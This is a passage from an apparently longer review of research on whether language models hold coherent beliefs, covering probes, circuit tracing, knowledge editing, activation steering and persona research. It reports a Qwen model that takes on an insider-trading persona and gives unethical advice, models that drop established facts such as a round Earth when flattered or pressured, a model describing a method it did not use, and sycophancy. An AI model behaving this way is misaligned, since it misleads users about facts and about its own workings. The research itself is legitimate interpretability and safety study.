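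### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

The rest of the network may weight the activations differently from the probe. Suppose one activation, m, is 1 when a city and country belong together and −1 when they don't. Another, t, is 1 when the whole statement is true and −1 when it is false. The network computes 2m + 0.5t and answers "True" if the result is positive. "Paris is in France" scores 2.5. "Paris is not in Australia" scores −1.5, because m is −1 and t is 1. "Paris is not in France" scores 1.5, because m is 1 and t is −1. The model gets both negated statements wrong, although a probe that reads only t would classify all three correctly.

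In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six models before and after post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Probes on all six pretrained models perfectly separated true negated geographic statements from false ones. He scored the models' answers with d′, the distance in standard deviations between the scores for true and false statements. Zero means no separation, a negative value means the model scores false statements higher on average, and the maximum in this test was 4.54.

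| Model | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The pretrained Gemma models seldom output either of the two expected words, so their first scores are less reliable. The pretrained OLMo 2 and Apertus models output "False" for almost every negated statement, including the true ones. Such a model is likely to label both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia" false, even though a probe can identify the true one.

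A probe trained on simple statements suggests why. When Laubrock applied it to negated statements, it ranked false ones above true ones in both models. The direction it had found tracked whether the city and country belonged together, like m in the example. After the first stage of post-training, the same kind of probe ranked negated statements correctly. Laubrock did not test whether individual answers followed the misleading direction.

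To test where the improvement came from, he took activations from the models after that first stage and inserted them into the pretrained models, halfway through the network and only at the positions after the statement. On a subset of the statements, this repaired the answers completely, raising d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus. By that depth, the important change was in how the models used the statement to form an answer.

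Post-training can also make this worse. Probes on the same models were good at distinguishing German texts written by people from those written by AI, but the models' answers were not, and post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity (d′) by a further 0.34 on average. In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but were reversed on chat messages. They matched what a probe trained on news would predict, even though the probes that read the texts themselves had hardly changed.

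## Whether one internal mechanism serves every use of a fact

Laubrock's pretrained models contained enough information to classify negated statements correctly, but apparently used the wrong part of it to produce their answers. Different questions about the same fact might also rely on different parts of a model. For example, a model could use one stored fact or three separate ones to answer what colour a banana is, whether a banana is yellow, and which fruits are yellow.

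People who argue for separate mechanisms usually cite the banana experiment. Anthropic's own account of it is more cautious than the press reports. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, as yes-or-no questions, whether the colour of a banana is yellow and whether it is red. Working backwards from the answers, they found that a feature for plausible properties of things led to "Yes" and a feature for discordant statements led to "No". Each feature was active for only one question. Both received strong input from the word "banana", but through different attention heads.

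The researchers call these concordance heads and discordance heads. Each head computes an attention score that determines how much information it carries from one word to another. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raised the score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, while pairing "banana" with "red" did the reverse.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, while the question still said "yellow". This changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Changing the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads, possibly because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single discordance head can signal that the statement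 must be false.

The same heads also helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23, so they are not a second store of facts about bananas. In the arithmetic case, they responded to whether the second number fitted a feature for numbers five apart. Kamath and colleagues again found no clear evidence that the model computed the sum first. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying, because the answer is far too large.

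Kamath and colleagues conclude that models have distinct mechanisms for computing an answer and for validating one, but they base this partly on other researchers' work on open models. All the banana questions they describe called for a yes or no, so they did not directly compare recalling the colour with checking it. In those questions, two sets of attention heads read the same kinds of features for the fruit and the colour and influence the same choice between yes and no. The Decoder reports that the mechanisms for knowing that bananas are yellow and for confirming it aren't connected, which Kamath and colleagues do not claim.

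### Circuit tracing

The banana experiment extends a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) for finding the steps between a prompt and its answer. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token, including what the attention heads have brought there. Single neurons in an MLP often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers replace them with features that are easier to interpret.

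1. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs from features, with a penalty for having many features active at once. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs from that layer onwards. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They substitute these features for the MLPs. The result is called the replacement model.
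3. For the prompt they want to study, they add back everything the features failed to reproduce and hold the attention patterns fixed. The output now matches the original model's exactly.
4. They draw an attribution graph, which links the words of the prompt, the active features, the leftover errors and the possible outputs. The strength of a link is the activation of its source multiplied by a connection weight. If three features contribute 3, 1.5 and −0.5 to a fourth, its total input is 4.
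5. They remove the parts of the graph that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth as many points, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.
6. They suppress some of the remaining features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

In one test, a small 18-layer model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph showed two main paths, one from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and the other from Michael Jordan to basketball. Suppressing the features for either "sport" or Michael Jordan strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other group of features, as expected if the paths are parallel. Recalling a single fact can therefore depend on more than one mechanism.

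The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. On the 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, in a test that excluded tokens the original predicted with 80% confidence or more. The exact match after the third step is not evidence that the copy is accurate, because the researchers produce it by adding the errors back. Only the interventions can show that the original model uses the mechanism in the graph.

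The graphs also don't show why an attention head carries information from one word and not another. Kamath and colleagues developed their extension to fill this gap, and the banana result depends on that extension. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applies circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. So a model may have a shared mechanism even when circuit tracing finds none.

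### Separate methods and shared features

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to add 36 and 59 by several routes. Ameisen and colleagues found one that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum, and these combine to give 95. When they suppressed the features for the final digit of 36, the model answered 98, keeping the tens digit but ending in 8 as if it had added 9 and 9. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for the final digit of 59 are suppressed, but the model answered 91, so this explanation is incomplete.

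When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. That method gives the right answer, but it isn't the one the model used. The model's training text presumably contains many descriptions of the schoolbook method and none of the parallel routes.

The best evidence for shared mechanisms comes from comparisons between languages. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Willison, 2025) points to Lindsey and colleagues' finding that similar circuits processed the same prompt in three languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of languages and studied them with the same kind of replacement features in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025). The models used very similar features across languages, and processing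 became language-specific only in later layers.

Those later layers could turn the same representation into different answers. This might explain some of the conflicts that Dragonevskiy found between Qwen2.5-7B's answers in Russian and English, but that test did not examine the model's features, so it can't show where the conflicts arose.

### One mechanism or consistent answers

A model has unity of mechanism for a fact if the same part of the model handles that fact in every use. Its answers have agreement of content if they are consistent with one another. Neither property guarantees the other.

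Two mechanisms can agree, as when the parallel routes and the schoolbook method both give 95. A single mechanism can also produce conflicting answers. Suppose a model has only one circuit for comparing the lengths of the Nile and the Amazon, and that circuit gives the claim that the Nile is longer a score of 1. The model answers yes when the total score is positive. If an irrelevant remark about coffee adds −2 to the total, the model answers yes without the remark and no with it.

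If a model's answers already agree, we can tell how many mechanisms produce them only when something changes, as with the family's two calendars. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out more generally that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data but respond differently to an intervention. Testing a model for unity of mechanism therefore requires changing something inside it.

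### Changing one fact and counting the consequences

The most concrete measure would be to change one fact that a model represents and then count how many of the answers that depend on it change as they should:

score = dependent answers that change correctly / dependent answers tested

For example, a tester might edit a model so that it places a clinic in Lyon instead of Leeds. The tester would then ask ten questions whose answers depend on the city, such as which country the clinic is in, which currency patients pay in and which language its signs use. If six of the ten answers change correctly, the score is 0.6.

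The tester also has to ask questions whose answers should stay the same after the edit, such as how many doctors work at the clinic and what the capital of Spain is. Otherwise an edit could score well while damaging everything else the model says about the clinic, or about France. It also helps to check first that the model can answer the ten questions about other places in Lyon, because a model that never learned which rivers run through the city will fail that question however it represents the clinic.

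Knowledge editing means changing facts in a model's weights, and ripple effects are the resulting changes in answers that depend on those facts. One simple way to edit a fact is to train the model on new text. After Davidson and colleagues did this, their models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one.

That could mean the models had separate mechanisms for giving an answer and for judging one. But the training may have added a second answer without removing the first, and such an incomplete edit could occur even in a model with only one mechanism.

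A weak edit can also produce a low score. Suppose the model represents the clinic's location as a single number, 1 for Leeds and −1 for Lyon, and every answer depends on that number. Six answers switch to Lyon when the number falls below 0, and the other four switch when it falls below −0.5. An edit that moves the number only to −0.2 changes six of the ten answers. A complete edit would change all ten, so the score of 0.6 is due to the weak edit rather than separate mechanisms in the model.

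A perfect score is also ambiguous, because an edit that affects many parts of a model may overwrite two copies of a fact at once. All ten answers would then change, although a narrower edit might have changed only six. A tester would have better evidence of separate mechanisms if one edit changed only those six answers and another changed only the other four. Strengthening the first edit should then leave the other four answers unchanged.

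### Fractured representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of training neural networks tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. In a fractured representation, the information behind a single concept is split into disconnected pieces, so an edit to the clinic's location would leave some dependent answers unchanged. In an entangled one, behaviours that should be independent affect each other, so the same edit might change the number of doctors the model gives.

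Kumar and colleagues studied small networks that each produce one picture. Some came from an open-ended search in which people repeatedly selected pictures they found interesting. The researchers trained other networks by the standard method to reproduce the same pictures. They could display each neuron's contribution as an image and see how the picture changed when they altered a weight. Changing one weight in a network from the search often altered a recognisable part of the picture as a unit, whereas similar changes in the conventionally trained networks tended to distort the picture.

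This comparison shows that networks with nearly the same output can be organised very differently inside. But it relies on looking at the images, so it does not give a coherence score. The networks are also tiny and do not process language. The result gives researchers a reason to look for fractured facts in language models, but not an estimate of how common they are.

### A shared workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude models have a small set of representations that many different computations can use. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which specialised processes share information by putting it in a common workspace.

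The researchers found these representations by measuring how small changes to the activations at each layer affect the model's later output, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gives a direction in the activations for every token in the vocabulary. The further the activations lie along a token's direction, the more likely the model generally is to output that token, immediately or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, after the table of derivatives it uses. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the main experiments are Anthropic's tests of its own models.

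When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the activation along the "spider" direction with an equal activation along the "ant" direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues tried such swaps on 50 questions of this kind and got the expected answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

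The same method gives causal evidence that the model uses some of the same internal representations across languages. When a prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" as well as the Chinese answer. Swapping the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

One of their experiments comes close to counting how many dependent answers change. They wrote 16 prompts, four each about countries, months, animals and number words. They then made 12 swaps in each category and tested each swap on all four prompts, for a total of 192 trials. When they replaced France with China, for example, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. The expected answer came first in 76 trials, or 40%. When the researchers doubled the strength of the swap, this rose to 101, or 53%.

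The model was the same both times, so at least some of the failures at normal strength came from a weak edit. Most failures occurred when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens, and results were worst for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that the lens may not find the right directions for them. The first explanation would mean that the workspace does not serve every concept, while the second would be a fault in the measurement.

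The total also doesn't show whether the answers about one concept change together. The 192 trials consist of 48 swaps, each tested on four prompts. The total would be 76 if 19 swaps had changed all four answers and the rest none, and each concept would then look unified wherever the swap worked. It would also be 76 if 28 swaps had changed two answers and the other 20 had changed one, but then every concept would look fragmented. A coherence score would therefore have to count the changed answers separately for each swap.

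Even then, the score would measure something different from knowledge editing. Swapping France for China changes which country the model answers about, but not its stored facts about either one. A successful swap shows that several computations can read the same representation of a country, but it doesn't show that the model stores each fact about that country only once. The swap also affects activations only while the model processes the prompt, whereas an edit to the weights persists.

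Gurnee and colleagues also found cases in which a model used the same piece of information through different internal mechanisms for different tasks. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed the question about it. The model said French when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it could still tell that a French sentence in the middle of the passage was in a different language. Results on eight passages followed the same pattern.

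The model treated line length similarly. When it continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. A swap that replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

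## Whether there is a single subject that could be coherent

After one of Gurnee and colleagues' swaps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that a Spanish passage was in French, but continued it in fluent Spanish. One could ask which language the model really thought it was, but Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that such questions make sense. The Decoder quotes him comparing a model to a book that calls pizza the best food on page 5 and pasta the best on page 17. He answers "It's a book!" when someone asks what the book really thinks.

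On this view, the questioner has made a category mistake, which means asking something that doesn't suit the kind of thing in question, such as how much Tuesday weighs. Batson offers only the comparison, but the argument behind it might run as follows:

1. Coherence is something we demand of a single believer.
2. A language model reproduces the views of many authors.
3. No part of the model settles the authors' disagreements.
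4. A model is therefore not a single believer, and it is a mistake to ask what it really thinks or to demand that it be coherent.

### Testing the premises

We also demand coherence of things that have no beliefs. If a drug handbook gives one maximum dose on page 5 and twice that dose on page 17, the publisher has to correct it, even if different doctors wrote the two pages. Batson's comparison looks stronger than it is because his example is whether pizza is better than pasta, which readers don't need a book to settle. It is plausible that coherent beliefs need a single believer, but not that coherence in general does.

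It is fair to describe pretraining as teaching a model to reproduce many authors. How this affects the pretrained network's coherence is partly a mathematical question, but it doesn't settle what the finished model does. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) warns against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model only predicts tokens because developers pretrained it to predict tokens. The inference ignores later training for other purposes, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. People also learn from parents, teachers and books that disagree, and can still form views of their own. Unlike a book, which contains only the sentences its authors wrote, a model has to compute answers to questions that none of the writers it learned from considered.

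The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing in the model settles the disagreements. The Decoder writes that a model contradicts itself by drawing on different parts of itself, with no central authority to coordinate them. The banana experiment doesn't establish this, since both sets of attention heads influenced the same choice between yes and no. A system can also settle disagreements without a central authority, as a committee does when it votes.

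Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations, and when they edited the activations to flip a square, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. But Millière and Buckner report that later work suggested the network has no single consistent procedure for tracking the board. It seems to use many local rules, some of which conflict, and to combine them into a prediction that is usually right.

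A combination of rules settles each conflict but may settle the same conflict differently when someone rewords the question. How often this happens varies between models. For example, o4-mini handled Gu and Chen's reworded problems much more consistently than GPT-5.4-mini.

Some models already settle conflicts more uniformly than others, and different training might improve them further, so attributing coherence to a model is not a category mistake like attributing weight to Tuesday. The argument supports a weaker conclusion, that for some models and some questions there may be no fact about what the model really thinks. Deciding whether that is true in a particular case requires evidence about that model and that question.

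### What it takes to have beliefs

Interpretationists, such as the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them best explains its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply this view to coding agents, which are language models that work through long programming tasks using tools. If an observer assumes that an agent believes a test is failing and wants it to pass, they can predict that the agent will open the relevant file, change the code and run the test again. If the agent treated the test as failing at one step and as passing at the next, for no reason, the assumption would not help the observer predict its behaviour.

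For an interpretationist, a system must show some coherence before we can attribute any beliefs to it, and it counts as a single believer to the extent that its behaviour fits together. This conflicts with the category-mistake argument's assumption that we must find a single believer before we can ask whether it is coherent.

Goldstein and Levinstein see several obstacles to treating current agents this way. An agent's goals come from the user's prompt, each session usually starts without memory of earlier ones, and several kinds of training and instruction shape its behaviour with no clear order of priority. They think instability may be the most serious obstacle, because a slight change in a prompt can greatly change the agent's behaviour. They suggest two possible replies.

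One view is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals. The agent that plays chess on Tuesday aims to win and doesn't share the goals of the agent that wrote a poem on Monday. On this view, two conflicting answers about the Nile and the Amazon come from two agents, neither of which has contradicted itself. This preserves the idea that an agent holds the beliefs, but it gives up the coherence across conversations that many users want. A patient who gets different opening hours from a clinic's assistant on two days still needs to know which are right, even if the answers came from separate agents.

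The other reply is that there is a single agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which it sometimes pursues by saying things it doesn't believe. This would explain why a model agrees with users who hold opposite opinions. But Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities became less coherent when a user mentioned having had coffee that morning. The reply explains this less easily, because incoherent probabilities would not obviously please that user. Unless the tester specifies beforehand which answers would please the user, almost any behaviour is compatible with the reply.

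*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that unstable performance is not enough to show that a model has no mind, because a failure may have a better explanation than the one critics often give. Critics reason that a model with an ability should succeed at every task that requires only that ability, so a failure suggests that its successes had some other cause. But models have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens and not as separate letters, which is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count.

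People also make systematic errors of judgment. They sometimes rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone, and their estimates can shift towards a number they have just heard. Psychologists attribute these errors to mental shortcuts and don't conclude that people can't judge probabilities. A believer therefore needn't be perfectly coherent, but interpretationism doesn't specify how much coherence is required, and the comparison with people doesn't show that every language model has enough to count as a believer.

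Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that believing something requires an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein expect it to be easier to settle whether language models meet this requirement than whether they meet the interpretationist one, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. Instability still matters, because a state that guides the answer to one prompt but not the next may not count as a belief.

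Millière and Buckner describe a test that could help locate the source of a model's error. Suppose a model writes "the key are" instead of "the key is", and a probe classifies the subject as plural from the model's activations. Researchers then change the activations so that the probe classifies the subject as singular. If the model now writes "is", it had probably misrepresented the subject. If the probe had classified the subject as singular from the start, the error would more likely have arisen later, when the model produced the verb.

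A tester could use the same method on the two answers about rivers. If the model represents the Nile as longer in both conversations, it has a stable representation that one of its answers contradicts. If the representation differs between the conversations, the model has no stable view for its answers to express. The method needs a probe that reliably reads how the model represents the rivers' lengths, and such a probe is hard to build for the same reasons that a reliable truth probe is.

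Even a stable representation that produces answers might not be a belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* considers the possibility that models accept claims as good enough to act on without believing them. During a trial, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent while privately doubting it, without being incoherent. Acceptance can change with the practical stakes, but belief should change only with the evidence. To distinguish the two, a tester would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and observe the model's behaviour. The paper argues that current probes are too coarse to do this.

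### Two scores instead of one

Some philosophers, including David Lewis, Andy Egan, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, think that people don't have a single body of beliefs either, but separate ones that guide them in different circumstances. This view is called fragmentation. Suppose a shop manager draws up the staff rota and leaves Monday blank because it is a public holiday. At home that evening, she plans to go to the bank on Monday. Her beliefs at work fit together, and so do her beliefs at home, but the two sets conflict. We would still say that she has beliefs, so a model's lack of one consistent set doesn't by itself show that it has no beliefs.

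If a believer can be fragmented, a single coherence score mixes how well the answers within each fragment fit together with how well the fragments agree. Suppose two models each give probabilities for rain and for a dry day, first as a weather forecaster and then as a travel agent. The scores below are arbitrage profits, and the score between roles uses only bets that compare the two roles' answers about the same event.

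| | As forecaster | As travel agent | Profit within each role | Profit between roles | Profit from all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | rain 70%, dry 30% | rain 40%, dry 60% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model B | rain 70%, dry 60% | rain 70%, dry 60% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

A bettor can exploit model A by selling half a ticket on rain to the forecaster at 70 cents and buying half a ticket from the travel agent at 40 cents. Neither role can be exploited on its own. Model B's probabilities fail to add up in the same way in both roles, so comparing the roles doesn't expose the mistake. The two models have the same pooled score but need different repairs. Model A has to use the same estimate in both roles, while model B has to make its probabilities add up.

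Dragonevskiy's results for Qwen2.5-7B look more like model A. Qwen2.5-7B was far more coherent within one format than across Russian and English formats, as we would expect if the format determined which body of information the model used.

The tester has to identify the fragments before looking at the answers. Otherwise, anyone could remove a contradiction by assigning the two answers to different fragments. If every answer were its own fragment, the score within fragments would be perfect, because a single probability can't conflict with itself. A good division would use few fragments and predict from the circumstances which answers the model will give to new questions. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* points out that finding one requires observing behaviour in many contexts, and doubts that probes alone could reveal the fragments.

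People can also repair the conflicts. The shop manager may remember the rota when her husband mentions the holiday, or discover her mistake when she gets to the bank and finds it closed. A model without memory between conversations can't compare the answers it gives in different ones, so its fragments can remain inconsistent unless someone else compares them.

### The trained character as the believer

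Another reply to Batson is that even if the network has no single view, the character that developers train it to play could be coherent. An actor who plays a pacifist on Monday and a general on Tuesday speaks lines that contradict one another, but the pacifist's views can still be consistent. Similarly, a network can write as a pirate or a poet, but developers train it to answer by default as a helpful assistant. Batson's remark that Claude sometimes "wanders off" fits this proposal better than the book comparison, since a conversation can depart from Claude only if Claude is something in particular.

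*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely a model keeps to this default character. The study used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard. The researchers combined five sets of instructions for each role with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They averaged the activations over the responses that played the role well enough, and separately over responses in which the model behaved normally.

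In all three models, the roles differed mainly along a similar dimension, with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other. The default assistant was close to the evaluator and consultant end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations of the default assistant minus those of the other roles. A response's position along this axis shows how closely the model's activations resemble those of the default assistant.

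Changing a model's position along this direction also changed its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues told an unaltered Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it in China. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. The direction also affected models that had only been pretrained. When pushed towards the assistant, they increasingly described themselves in terms of helpful human roles, such as therapists and consultants. So the assistant may itself be a blend of characters from many authors, but it can still become a stable character.

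To find out how stable it is, the researchers had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next response, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position moved from one response to the next. "Drift" is therefore slightly misleading, because the position seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before.

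In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. The model moved far from the assistant persona and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it moved back and then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the model from leaving its default character, by a method they call activation capping:

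h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position the researchers allow. If τ is 5 and the model's position is 2, the formula adds 3 units along v. If the position is 7, nothing changes. Applying the method to several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a malicious role, without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best settings using these same tests, so the result may somewhat overstate the method's benefit.

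Lu and colleagues suggest that a model's position on the axis could serve as a real-time measure of its coherence. It more accurately measures whether the model stays in the assistant character. A model could stay fully in that character and still give contradictory answers about the Nile, or it could move far from the assistant and play a pirate whose story never contradicts itself. Distance from the assistant also doesn't show which character has replaced it. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon roles were about equally far away, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Once someone caps the activations, a good position no longer shows that the character is stable, because the cap enforces that position. The drop in harmful answers is better evidence, since it comes from the model's behaviour.

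Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure single traits instead of overall resemblance to the assistant. Each vector is a direction in the activations for a trait such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. According to Lu and colleagues, the vectors can detect changes in a model's character after further training, and developers could use them during training to prevent such changes. Unlike a single axis, a set of vectors could show that a model had become more sycophantic while its other traits stayed the same. But the vectors would still measure how the character behaves, not whether its statements are consistent with each other.

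### Whether the character keeps its beliefs

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested the content of what models say. A core belief is one on which many others depend, so giving it up would mean revising much of one's picture of the world. The researchers chose five candidates: the Earth is not flat, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, two plus two is four, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They regard the last as the least central.

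They tried to persuade eight models from October 2025 and eight from February 2026 to abandon each claim, holding five conversations per claim with each model. The simulated user never offered evidence about the claim itself. In different messages, the user appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model can't check its training data and so has no right to be certain, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised its way of arguing. A model failed if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment, but not if it only admitted some uncertainty.

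Sokol and colleagues found a way to make every model fail. The older models typically gave way within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship worked on all eight of them. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals but yielded to arguments about whether they could know anything.

These results show that failures occur, but not how often, because a model counted as failing if it gave way in any of the five conversations. If the conversations were independent, a model with a 20% chance of giving way in each would have a 67% chance of failing by this standard. The paper also describes the procedure inconsistently. In one description, each conversation stopped when the model gave way, and in another, it continued for 20 turns. Only the second procedure could show whether models return to their original answer.

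The results also don't show that models lack core beliefs. Sokol and colleagues didn't test whether the same pressure would dislodge less central beliefs more easily, as we would expect if models had core beliefs. They also didn't test people, though they expect that a person who couldn't answer the argument would more often admit it and go on believing that the Earth is round. They note that no model did this at the point where it gave way, but a model that did this wouldn't have counted as giving way, so the observation adds little.

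The user often demanded consistency, for example by telling a model that it must accept its limits consistently and treat all claims as equally uncertain. The model could have restored consistency by withdrawing its concession, but in the failures it withdrew the well-established claim instead. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat, it explained the horizon and day and night to match. Its later statements were consistent with each other, but they contradicted what it had said at the start and what it would say in a new conversation. A score that measured only agreement among the latest statements would have been high.

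The character proposal therefore gives developers something definite to stabilise, but they need separate measures for how the character behaves and what it asserts. Playing a flat-earther in a story shouldn't count as a lapse, and the study rightly excluded answers that the model presented as hypothetical. The researchers acknowledge that a model might sometimes have been playing along without saying so.

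### Requirements without a believer

If all these replies fail and a language model has no more beliefs than a book, researchers could not correctly say that it lied about what it believed, or that utilities fitted to its choices revealed what it wanted. They could say only that its answers followed certain patterns.

The coherence requirements for a model's answers could stay the same even if there is no single subject behind them. A bookmaker whose computer offers incoherent odds will lose money to a careful bettor, whatever the computer believes, if anything. The arbitrage profit depends only on the odds, and a test for contradictions depends only on the statements and their meanings. A developer can test a model's answers for arbitrage and contradictions, and reject a model that does badly.

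If there is no single subject whose beliefs the model's answers express, only the model's purpose can determine which answers should agree. A clinic could require its assistant to give the same opening hours in every conversation, language and role, but let it vary its greetings and recommend different novels to different patients.

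## What happens when models are trained to be coherent

A clinic may want its model to give the same opening hours in every conversation. Ordinary training may not achieve this, because it scores one text at a time and never compares an answer with what the model says elsewhere. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that consistency can emerge from such training if the data are regular and broad enough and the model is flexible enough to learn them. But they think developers have nearly run out of easily obtained text, and models are still inconsistent.

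### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy proves that for one kind of training text, even perfect prediction produces incoherence. Suppose two authors write equally often about the same statement, which the first always asserts and the second always denies. The first writes formally 70% of the time and informally 30% of the time, and the second does the reverse. The correlation between style and author, ρ, is then 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a formal text comes from the first author is:

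(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

A perfect predictor therefore gives the statement a probability of 70% in a formal text and 30% in an informal one, or (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2 in general. Within each style, its probabilities for the statement and its denial add up to 100%, so the conflict appears only between styles. More text or a larger model won't remove it, because 70% and 30% are the true frequencies. A predictor that gave 50% in both styles would be coherent, but its average penalty for this statement would rise from 0.61 to 0.69, so training would push it back towards incoherence.

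A bettor can sell the model a ticket on the statement for 70 cents in the formal style and buy one from it for 30 cents in the informal style. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 40 cents, which is the guaranteed profit of ρ in Dragonevskiy's theorem. But the bettor has traded a whole ticket each way, for a total stake of 2. Arbitrage profit caps the total stake at 1, as does the paper's definition, so the bettor can trade only half a ticket each way and makes ρ/2, or 0.2. This matches the distance from coherence, since both credences have to move 20 percentage points to meet at 50%.

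Style is evidence about who wrote a text, so one could object that the predictor would be irrational to ignore it. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that this evidence disappears when people start using the model. The person asking a question chooses its language and format, and that choice is not evidence of whether a statement is true. Training never teaches the model which differences it should then ignore. On this view, the fault is a mismatch between imitating authors and answering questions. The reply is convincing when the same question about a mountain's height is asked in Russian and English, but it depends on the developer having decided which changes of context are irrelevant.

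Dragonevskiy also concludes that only a training term that compares contexts can close the gap. This goes further than the theorem, which concerns models that imitate the two authors. If developers instead rewarded the correct answer in each style, the best possible model would give the same answer in both, even though the reward still scored one answer at a time. Developers know the correct answers to only some questions, so the benefit would have to carry over to the rest. Andrews cites some evidence that it can. In a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, rewarding a model according to how its forecasts turned out reduced its violations on the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues, although the reward did not target consistency.

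### Training against a bettor

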